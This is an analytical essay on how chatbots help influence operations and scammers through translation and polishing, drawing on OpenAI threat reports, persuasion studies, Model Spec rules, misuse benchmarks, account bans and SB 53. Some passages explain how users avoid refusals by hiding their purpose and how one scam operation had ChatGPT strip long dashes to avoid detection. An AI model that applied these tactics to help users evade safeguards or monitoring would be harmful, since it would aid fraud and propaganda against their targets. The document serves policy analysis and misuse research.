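The "Fish Food" operators also used ChatGPT to edit what looked like a proposal for election interference in Africa that would involve local agents and large public events as well as online activity. Their most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Text would account for little of that, which fits Musser's view that writing is often a small part of a campaign's cost. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

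### Articles that had to get past an editor

Anyone can post on X, but an outside contributor usually needs an editor's approval to appear in a newspaper. If clumsy language held propagandists back, the effect should have been strongest in newspapers, because an editor can reject an article that sounds foreign.

In an operation called "Trolling Stone", Russian-speaking users defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They used ChatGPT to translate articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and regional news outlets in Argentina apparently published some of them. The operation's own Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of 4 because of the articles.

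"No Bell", a probably Russian operation, got the same rating. Its user had ChatGPT write commentary on African politics, which news websites in several African countries published, often under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found only his byline on 53 articles and no credible evidence that he existed. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that Microsoft's news portal MSN republished some of the operation's articles.

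The case most relevant to polishing is Iranian. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed "Bogus Bylines", a group that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. According to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to check the text against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. After approving its revisions, they had it write a covering email to the editor.

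*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operation got a 4, while most of the campaigns OpenAI tracks get a 1 or a 2. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks the language made a real difference. He told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

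All three operations placed articles, and all three got a 4 on the Breakout Scale, which defines a 4 as reaching mainstream media. The ratings therefore add no evidence that fluency matters when an editor reads the text. That evidence has to come from why editors accepted the articles, and there are several possible explanations besides good English.

Some editors hardly checked what they published. The "No Bell" user's articles contained long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. Someone removed the dashes from one article, which garbled the text, and a Ghanaian website published it anyway. That website probably wouldn't have rejected an article for slightly foreign English.

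Trust in an intermediary also matters. One of the Iranian columns reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. Mina writes that the publisher found the column thoughtful and, because of that relationship, didn't verify the author's identity. Fluency may have helped the column get past PeaceVoice, but after that the publisher's trust in PeaceVoice mattered a lot. At Daily Kos, an American site where one of the invented journalists posted, staff don't review community posts before they appear.

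Operators can also pay to have articles published. OpenAI found that a Chinese operation had placed long articles critical of the United States in Latin American media, and thinks it may have done so at least partly by paying. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the "Trolling Stone" articles were submitted or accepted.

The timing of "Bogus Bylines" suggests that the subject mattered too. Its earliest known article appeared in July 2025, but publication sped up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. The operators had been able to get good English from ChatGPT all along, but once the war began, both they and editors had more reason to want articles about it.

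A comparison within the operation avoids some of these problems. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the same group also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles, written with the same model by the same operators, got into outlets with large audiences (one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers). This difference fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler explanation that an established outlet already has readers. Johnson reports that readers didn't respond much to the articles either.

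I think fluency probably matters to an editor who reads unsolicited submissions carefully. The closest parallel is the trial in which a writing checker helped job seekers get hired, since employers also choose among strangers partly by their writing. But that checker predates ChatGPT, and the Iranian operators already had English drafts, so ChatGPT's polishing may have added little beyond what a 2022 grammar checker offered. A grammar checker could not, however, tailor an article to each outlet's rules.

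If OpenAI still has the drafts that the operators pasted in, it could test this fairly cheaply. It could show editors either a draft or the revised version, without saying where it came from, and ask whether they would publish it. It could also show them a version of the draft corrected by an older grammar checker, which would provide the missing baseline. If editors accepted 5% of the drafts and 15% of the revised articles, about 140 judgements of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than a phishing experiment needs.

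### Copied and hired English

Before chatbots, propagandists could get fluent text by copying it or hiring someone to write it, and two of the operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 still did.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* points out that the real experts on the list, some from the Council, had never agreed to be listed.

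OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, came from a research institute but was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The copied articles were in good English because professionals had written them.

The operators' own writing was worse. One text called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software hadn't translated the Russian word for "traffic light". An associated Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Even so, the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each, while the promotional posts that ChatGPT wrote for social media typically got few views. OpenAI doesn't say how many subscribers the channel with the strange English had, and some of the channels'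 subscribers may not have been real people. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of 3 overall.

The operation that spread furthest, "Dark Clark", relied mostly on people. OpenAI exposed it together with "Bogus Bylines". It was a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of the centre's material. The Russians primarily used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. ChatGPT's Spanish may have mattered most there, because a forged official document has to sound right to local readers.

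Bolivia's government denied a claim, made in one fake recording, that it was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. In Peru, the group claimed to have tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI gave the operation a 5, though NPR reports that the group also took credit for some events it hadn't caused.

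| Operation | Main source of the text it published | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Copied articles, with promotional posts by ChatGPT | Lower end of 3 |
| Fish Food | ChatGPT, alongside the network's other material | Top end of 3 |
| Trolling Stone | ChatGPT, partly as a translator | Low end of 4 |
| No Bell | ChatGPT | Low end of 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Operators' drafts, revised by ChatGPT | 4 |
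| Dark Clark | Local staff, with some fakes by ChatGPT | 5 |

Six operations are too few to show what causes a high rating, especially as OpenAI sees only groups that use its models. But they show that evaluators need to consider more than translation software when they choose a baseline for propaganda, because a group that can copy a professional's article or hire local writers already has fluent text. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that they "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

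### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of how AI changed a real operation comes from DCWeekly, a Russian campaign's website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published. Until 20 September 2023, it copied stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. This was visible in one article, which ended with a note mentioning "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

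The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times the earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that drop as the baseline. They had no comparison site, and they acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

Little of this increase can have come from correcting English, because the copied articles were already fluent and copying takes less work than writing. The site also used AI to score possible stories by importance, so choosing and publishing stories may have become more automatic. Rewriting also let the operators give a mainstream article a cynical slant, use sources in Russian, and avoid leaving sentences that a reader could trace to the original with a web search.

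To measure the range of topics, the researchers had software estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and one that mixes many topics has a high entropy. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper calls almost twice as high, although it is a rise of about 55%.

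This is a weak measure of the site's range. Because it averages the entropy of individual articles, it shows that the average article mixed more topics. A site with 28 articles, each on a single different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics. Articles also mentioned guns and crime more often after the switch, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of the war that began in Israel that October.

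Wack and colleagues then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds were persuasive, and the older articles persuaded slightly more people, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were copied from fluent writers, we can infer that AI rewriting did no obvious damage, but not how much it would help a propagandist with poor English.

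The site's greatest success, helping to spread an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, didn't depend on volume either. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the story on social media. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of other articles mainly served to make the site look real. If so, AI reduced the work of making it look real, and the value of that depends on how many articles a fake news site needs before visitors trust it.

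### Propaganda with grammar mistakes

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had links to Iran or Russia. The articles contained typos and grammatical mistakes that suggested a non-native writer. The researchers had GPT-3, which newer models have long since surpassed, write three articles on each subject. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.

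| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with reading nothing, which was 3.9 points less than the existing propaganda did. The original articles nearly doubled agreement despite their mistakes, even though only about half of their readers thought they were well written. Poor English evidently didn't stop people from being persuaded once they had read an article. Nobody tested the same articles with the mistakes corrected, so the mistakes may still have made the originals less persuasive.

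The edited prompt comes closest to testing human polishing. The researchers replaced an excerpt from the original article with a clear statement of the article's main claim, and corrected the English in the sample articles they gave GPT-3. Agreement rose by 2.9 points, to about the level the original propaganda produced. Some of that gain probably came from the clearer claim, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the better English.

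The 52.7% figure exaggerates what a propagandist could achieve by choosing the best draft. The researchers used the survey results to identify the best article on each subject, so the winners' scores partly reflect luck. If the participants were spread evenly over all 42 articles, each article had about 390 readers. With groups of that size, the best of three equally persuasive articles would score about 2 points above their average by chance alone. A propagandist would also have to guess which draft was best. Still, choosing among drafts may well help a propagandist more than correcting them.

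### From views to changed opinions

None of the operations' records show that anyone changed their mind. Before chatbots, Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone around the 2016 American election. It had a staff of 400 and produced almost 1,000 posts and other items a week at its height. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that researchers still debate what effect the agency had. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but considers its influence on public opinion an open question.

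A change in opinion wouldn't show that an operation had worked either, because propagandists often choose subjects that people already worry about. In 2026, accounts linked to China campaigned against American data centres by playing on existing concerns about energy prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity, so if Americans turned against data centres that year, their electricity bills would be a more likely reason than the campaign.

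The surveys measured opinions only among people who had agreed to read an article, and only right after they read it. A rough calculation shows how much depends on getting people to read at all. Suppose the "Fish Food" post with 150,000 views had linked to an article like those in Goldstein's experiment, 1% of viewers had read it, and they had reacted like the survey participants. About 345 more people would agree with the article's claim if it were the original propaganda, mistakes included, and about 290 more if GPT-3 had written it. If the post with 57 views had carried the link instead, either version would probably have had one reader at most.

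## How developers and laws treat requests to translate and edit

Suppose an evaluator establishes that ChatGPT gets a fraudster ten more replies per 10,000 messages than an older translator would. OpenAI could use that number to decide whether ChatGPT should answer a single request, whether to ban the account that sent it, and whether to release the model at all. The number matters most for the single request, since a refusal would prevent ten replies at most. A ban might be worthwhile even if the number were zero, because the account's history can help investigators shut down the rest of the scam. Withholding the model would prevent the same ten replies, but it would also deprive every honest user of the model.

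### Text the user already has

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, a model should translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that the user pastes in, even if it would refuse to write the same text itself. In one example, a user wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model should simply translate the question. The main exception is sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce in any form.

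OpenAI applies the marginal-risk view to individual requests. It argues that the "incremental risk" is minimal because the user already has the content, and that many tools without advanced AI can translate or check spelling. It also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation.

The first of these arguments applies better to a drug recipe than to a scam. Someone who can read a recipe in English gains little from a German version, but a scam message does no harm until the victim can read it. The Cambodian gang that staged a WhatsApp conversation about investments already had the text in Chinese, which few of its American targets could have read. So for fraud, the case for translating depends almost entirely on whether other tools are available, and those tools are much better for Serbian than for Icelandic.

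The permission also has limits. The model may not add disallowed content, refine dangerous details, or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity. In a bomb recipe, the dangerous detail might be a quantity. In a scam, it might be the tone, so it's harder to say where polishing ends and deception begins:

| Request about a scam message | Tool from before ChatGPT | What the chatbot contributes |
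|---|---|---|
| Translate it | Online translator | The same message in another language |
| Correct the grammar | Grammar checker | Fewer mistakes |
| Make it sound like an American lawyer | Tone suggestions at most | A more believable false identity |
| Add a deadline and a reason to tell nobody | None | New pressure on the victim |
| Answer the victim's reply | None | A new message |

The permission clearly covers the first two requests but not the last two. The request for a lawyer's tone is borderline, because OpenAI allows paraphrasing but this paraphrase makes the lie more convincing. An evaluator would also credit the chatbot with little uplift for the first two requests and much more for the last two, so OpenAI's rule matches differences in uplift fairly well here.

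OpenAI's approach follows uplift less closely when users reveal what they are doing. The company wants its models to refuse anyone who states an illicit purpose, even if the models would give someone else the same information, because helping would implicitly endorse the crime. A fraudster who writes "translate this for my scam" should therefore get a refusal, while one who pastes in the same message without comment will probably get a translation, though the uplift is the same. The model isn't supposed to ask about users' intentions to decide whether to help, so a fraudster can avoid the refusal by not mentioning the scam.

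The same document also forbids models from writing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, such as posts that play on the economic anxieties of young Britons. But the permission to transform text covers such content, so a model may translate or correct a targeted post that a propagandist has already written, as long as it adds no new manipulation. OpenAI also allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience.

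OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation, according to its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found many passages moved or reworded, but considered the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The reasoning about translation probably still reflects OpenAI's approach, though the wording may have changed.

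Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists factors for Claude to weigh, including how likely and how severe the harm would be and how much difference Claude's help would make. If the information is freely available, that is a reason to answer, but not a decisive one. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. For example, if one in 10,000 people who ask for a translation is a fraudster, and he could use Google Translate instead, the best policy is to translate.

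Anthropic's constitution for Claude also takes a user's stated purpose into account. For example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants the knife to kill his sister. The constitution also notes that Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse.

### What misuse benchmarks leave out

Developers use benchmarks to check whether their models refuse harmful requests. Two of the best known are meant to exclude requests that a web search could satisfy, since a model that repeats a public web page adds little risk.

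Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built HarmBench (2024) from 510 harmful requests. They preferred requests that a search engine couldn't answer well, and they included 100 that come with a background passage, partly because a search can't supply an answer tailored to that passage. One of the requests without a passage is for a text message that sends bank customers to a fake login page. It tests whether a model will write a scam message, but not whether it will translate a fraudster's existing message into Japanese.

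For StrongREJECT (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues wrote or selected 313 questions and likewise avoided those whose answers were easy to find online. An AI grader decides whether the model refused, and marks how specific and how convincing its answer was, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score therefore runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully specific and convincing one.

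The search filter excludes information that is easy to find, but it lets through translation requests even though translation is a service that is easy to obtain. No search will turn up a Japanese version of a message that a fraudster wrote this morning, so a request to translate it looks like one that only a model can satisfy, although a free website will do it in a second.

The scoring doesn't correct this. Suppose a grader gave a chatbot's translation 5 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, and an older translation tool's version 5 and 4. The chatbot would score 1 and the older tool 0.875. A developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had failed badly, although its advantage over the older tool was 0.125. If benchmark designers wanted to include translation and polishing, they could run the same texts through an older tool and report the difference. They would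 need to test several languages, because the difference varies so much between them.

### The gray zone

Even a well-designed rule for single requests can't stop most scams, because the request usually looks innocent. OpenAI points out that spam and scams depend on how people use a text after the model produces it, so the company deals with them mainly through monitoring and enforcement.

In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. To find abusers without disrupting ordinary users, OpenAI looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests.

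To see why this works better, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and an investigator looks for three kinds of behaviour. The last two resemble what one Cambodian operation did with ChatGPT.

| What the account does | Share of scammers who do it | Share of honest users who do it | Chance that the user is a scammer, given everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates messages to strangers about money | 80% | 2% | 0.4% |
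| Writes biographies for employees of an invented firm | 40% | 0.4% | 29% |
| Pastes in a stranger's reply and asks for an answer in an employee's name | 50% | 0.5% | 98% |

If OpenAI banned everyone who showed the first behaviour, about 250 of every 251 banned users would be honest. If it banned only those who showed all three behaviours, about one in 40 would be.

The calculation assumes that the behaviours are unrelated among honest users, which is too optimistic. A novelist writing about a scam compound or someone who trains bank staff to recognise fraud might do all three. The true error rate would therefore be higher than one in 40, and a mistaken ban harms an honest user much more than a refused translation does. To judge patterns, the provider also has to examine what people write over days or weeks, which many honest users would dislike.

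### Banning a scammer who gains nothing

OpenAI bans accounts even when it finds that ChatGPT gave their users no new abilities. Between February 2024, when it began publishing its findings, and its October 2025 report, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In each of that report's three hacking cases, it disabled the accounts and shared identifying details with other companies.

The shared information can be more useful than the ban. In one case, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which helped connect the account to a known hacking group. Anthropic's published report on an influence operation enabled OpenAI to link the operation to a group it had already banned. An older translation tool without user accounts would not have produced such evidence.

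Suppose a gang makes $5,000 from every 10,000 messages, whether it uses a chatbot or an equally good translator. The chatbot's uplift is zero, and victims would lose just as much if it refused to translate. But the gang's chats with it contain the names of the gang's fake investment firms. If the provider shares those names with a messaging app, and the app removes enough of the gang's groups to cut its takings by a tenth, victims keep $500 for every 10,000 messages. An evaluator who measured only uplift would miss this benefit.

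Bans also take up the gang's time, though perhaps not much. Musser estimated that getting around a ban costs about $7 in labour on average. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. It found that one Cambodian operation had told ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that might give it away. Users also combine several companies' models, so one company may see only part of an operation.

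The main risk of a ban is that the gang will move to a tool nobody monitors and send victims nearly the same messages. When uplift is small, it can make sense to let the model keep translating while investigators collect evidence, since each day of delay adds little harm. When uplift is large, as it may be for a gang that has the chatbot run whole conversations, waiting harms victims much more and the provider should act sooner. Small uplift is therefore a good reason not to refuse single requests, but the provider should still investigate the account.

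### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI estimates that people also use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages, up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. It has seen evidence of such checks millions of times a month. In every scam operation in its October 2025 report, the model had helped people recognise the scam.

"Up to three times" is the top of a range, and scam uses are harder to count than scam checks. People worried about a message usually ask openly whether it's a scam, while scammers hide their purpose among ordinary translation requests. If OpenAI recognised only half of the scam uses, a measured ratio of three to one would really be 1.5 to one.

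The estimate can help justify releasing a chatbot, but it doesn't justify tolerating the scammers who use it. Suppose that checking a suspicious message with the chatbot saves people $20 more on average than asking a relative would, and that each scam use costs victims $50 more than if the scammer had used an older translator. With three checks for every scam use, the benefit is $60 and the harm is $50, so people are better off with the chatbot. But OpenAI can ban scammers and still help their targets. If it stopped half of the scam uses, the net benefit would rise from $10 to $35.

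### Why frontier frameworks mostly leave out fraud and persuasion

Developers usually decide whether to release a model based on their frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve of these frameworks and found that they focus on predefined categories of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. If a framework doesn't already cover fraud, testing is therefore unlikely to lead the developer to add it.

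OpenAI used to track persuasion, which its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed alongside hacking, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, it compared the model's political articles and chats with professional writers' articles. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, and its text narrowly received a "medium" rating for persuasion. Because professional writers are a demanding baseline, a propagandist who writes poor English would gain more from GPT-4o than this comparison suggests, though a translator could also have provided some of that gain.

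In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. To remain a tracked category, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

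Recorded fraud losses are far below that level. Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, and only some of those crimes involved AI. Even if victims reported only a fifth of their losses, the total would be about $105 billion, and translation could account for only a small part of that.

Hacking is an example of a capability that meets the standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, an ability no free website offered in 2022.

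It is reasonable to leave translation and polishing out of these decisions. The case for leaving out persuasion is weaker, because it includes abilities that older tools lacked, such as adapting an argument to what someone has just said. A company that relies on account bans finds out about a new form of persuasion only after people have begun to use it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists it as a risk that companies must assess.

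### Information and services in SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The law covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. Developers can therefore use a textbook or a website as a baseline, but not a rival's chatbot, so the exemption doesn't grow as more chatbots come out. Meta similarly removed general-purpose AI from its baseline in 2026.

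The exemption covers "information", and it's unclear whether that includes translations. A literal reading probably excludes them, because no public source contained an English version of the Cambodian gang's invented conversation before ChatGPT produced one. But translations might still fit the exemption's purpose, because anyone could have pasted the Chinese text into an online translator and got something similar. If the purpose decides, the answer would also depend on the language. A Serbian translation might be "substantially similar" to the online translator's, while one in Egyptian Arabic would not.

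Google Translate, a common alternative to a chatbot, has also begun to use Google's Gemini models. A translator built on a foundation model may not count as a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer might have to compare its chatbot with an older translator that fewer and fewer people use.

Another exemption, which fits services better, excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If a gang relied mainly on phone lists, fake websites and payment accounts, and used a chatbot to translate a few messages that Google Translate could have handled, the developer could argue that the model's contribution wasn't material. That would be harder to argue if the chatbot had held most of the conversations.

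In practice, the two exemptions would rarely matter for ordinary fraud, because the law would rarely cover it in the first place. The law covers theft by deception only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the workers in scam compounds supervise their chats closely. The amounts are also too small. All the romance scams reported to the FBI in 2025 added up to $929 million, less than the law requires from a single incident.

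New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a different test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. If a person used a model to cause the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if they were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, lawmakers rewrote much of it to follow California's law.

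The original New York test suits translation better than an exemption for public information does, because the test applies to services as well as facts. It would also have made uplift directly relevant. If scammers get 100 replies using a chatbot and would have got 90 using a translator, the chatbot is hardly a substantial factor in the fraud. It might be one if it lets the same staff handle three times as many victims.
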